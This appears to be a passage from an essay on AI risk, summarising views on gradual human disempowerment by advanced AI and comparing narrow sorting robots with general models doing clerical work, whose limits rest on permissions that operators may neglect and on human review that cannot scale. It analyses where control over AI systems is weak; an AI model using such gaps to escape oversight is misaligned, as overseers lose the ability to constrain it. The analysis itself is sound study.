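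This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would proceed smoothly, but a less convincing reason to think that people would prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues consider attempts to protect human power through the state and culture, but argue that economic pressure would weaken them. A strike works while the firm still needs the strikers, so opposition is most likely to succeed early, before the harm is obvious. Jedlička thinks that the expectation of advanced AI could cause major social conflict even before the technology arrives.

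Hanson is more optimistic. He argues that large organisations have always wasted resources and supported parasites, yet people have got more of what they want from them over time. He expects advanced software to rely on law and property rights to keep other software in check, and thinks the same rules can protect people. They would do more for people who own something than for people whose only valuable possession was their ability to work.

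### Sorting robots and invoice clerks

A parcel-sorting robot is built to be narrow, and the first three premises are largely true of it. It needs an arm, a camera and a conveyor belt. A fence around it limits the harm to people nearby, and an engineer can inspect it much like any other machine. But the fence limits that harm more than the robot's narrowness does. Knight Capital's router was also built for one task, but nothing limited what it could buy. Operators can neglect the limits on a simple machine as easily as those on an intelligent one.

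When a general model does clerical work, the limit on the harm it can do depends on permissions that somebody has to choose, maintain and add up across all its copies. Human review works for occasional large decisions but not for thousands of small ones. The evidence on permissions also gives little reason to think that operators will keep the limits in place when nobody requires them to.

The clerk is much more useful. A machine built only to sort parcels can't answer a supplier's email, which is why firms give such work to general models. The workers that are easiest to keep within limits can do only part of what rlsj hoped for, and much of the rest falls to workers whose limits last only as long as their operators maintain them.
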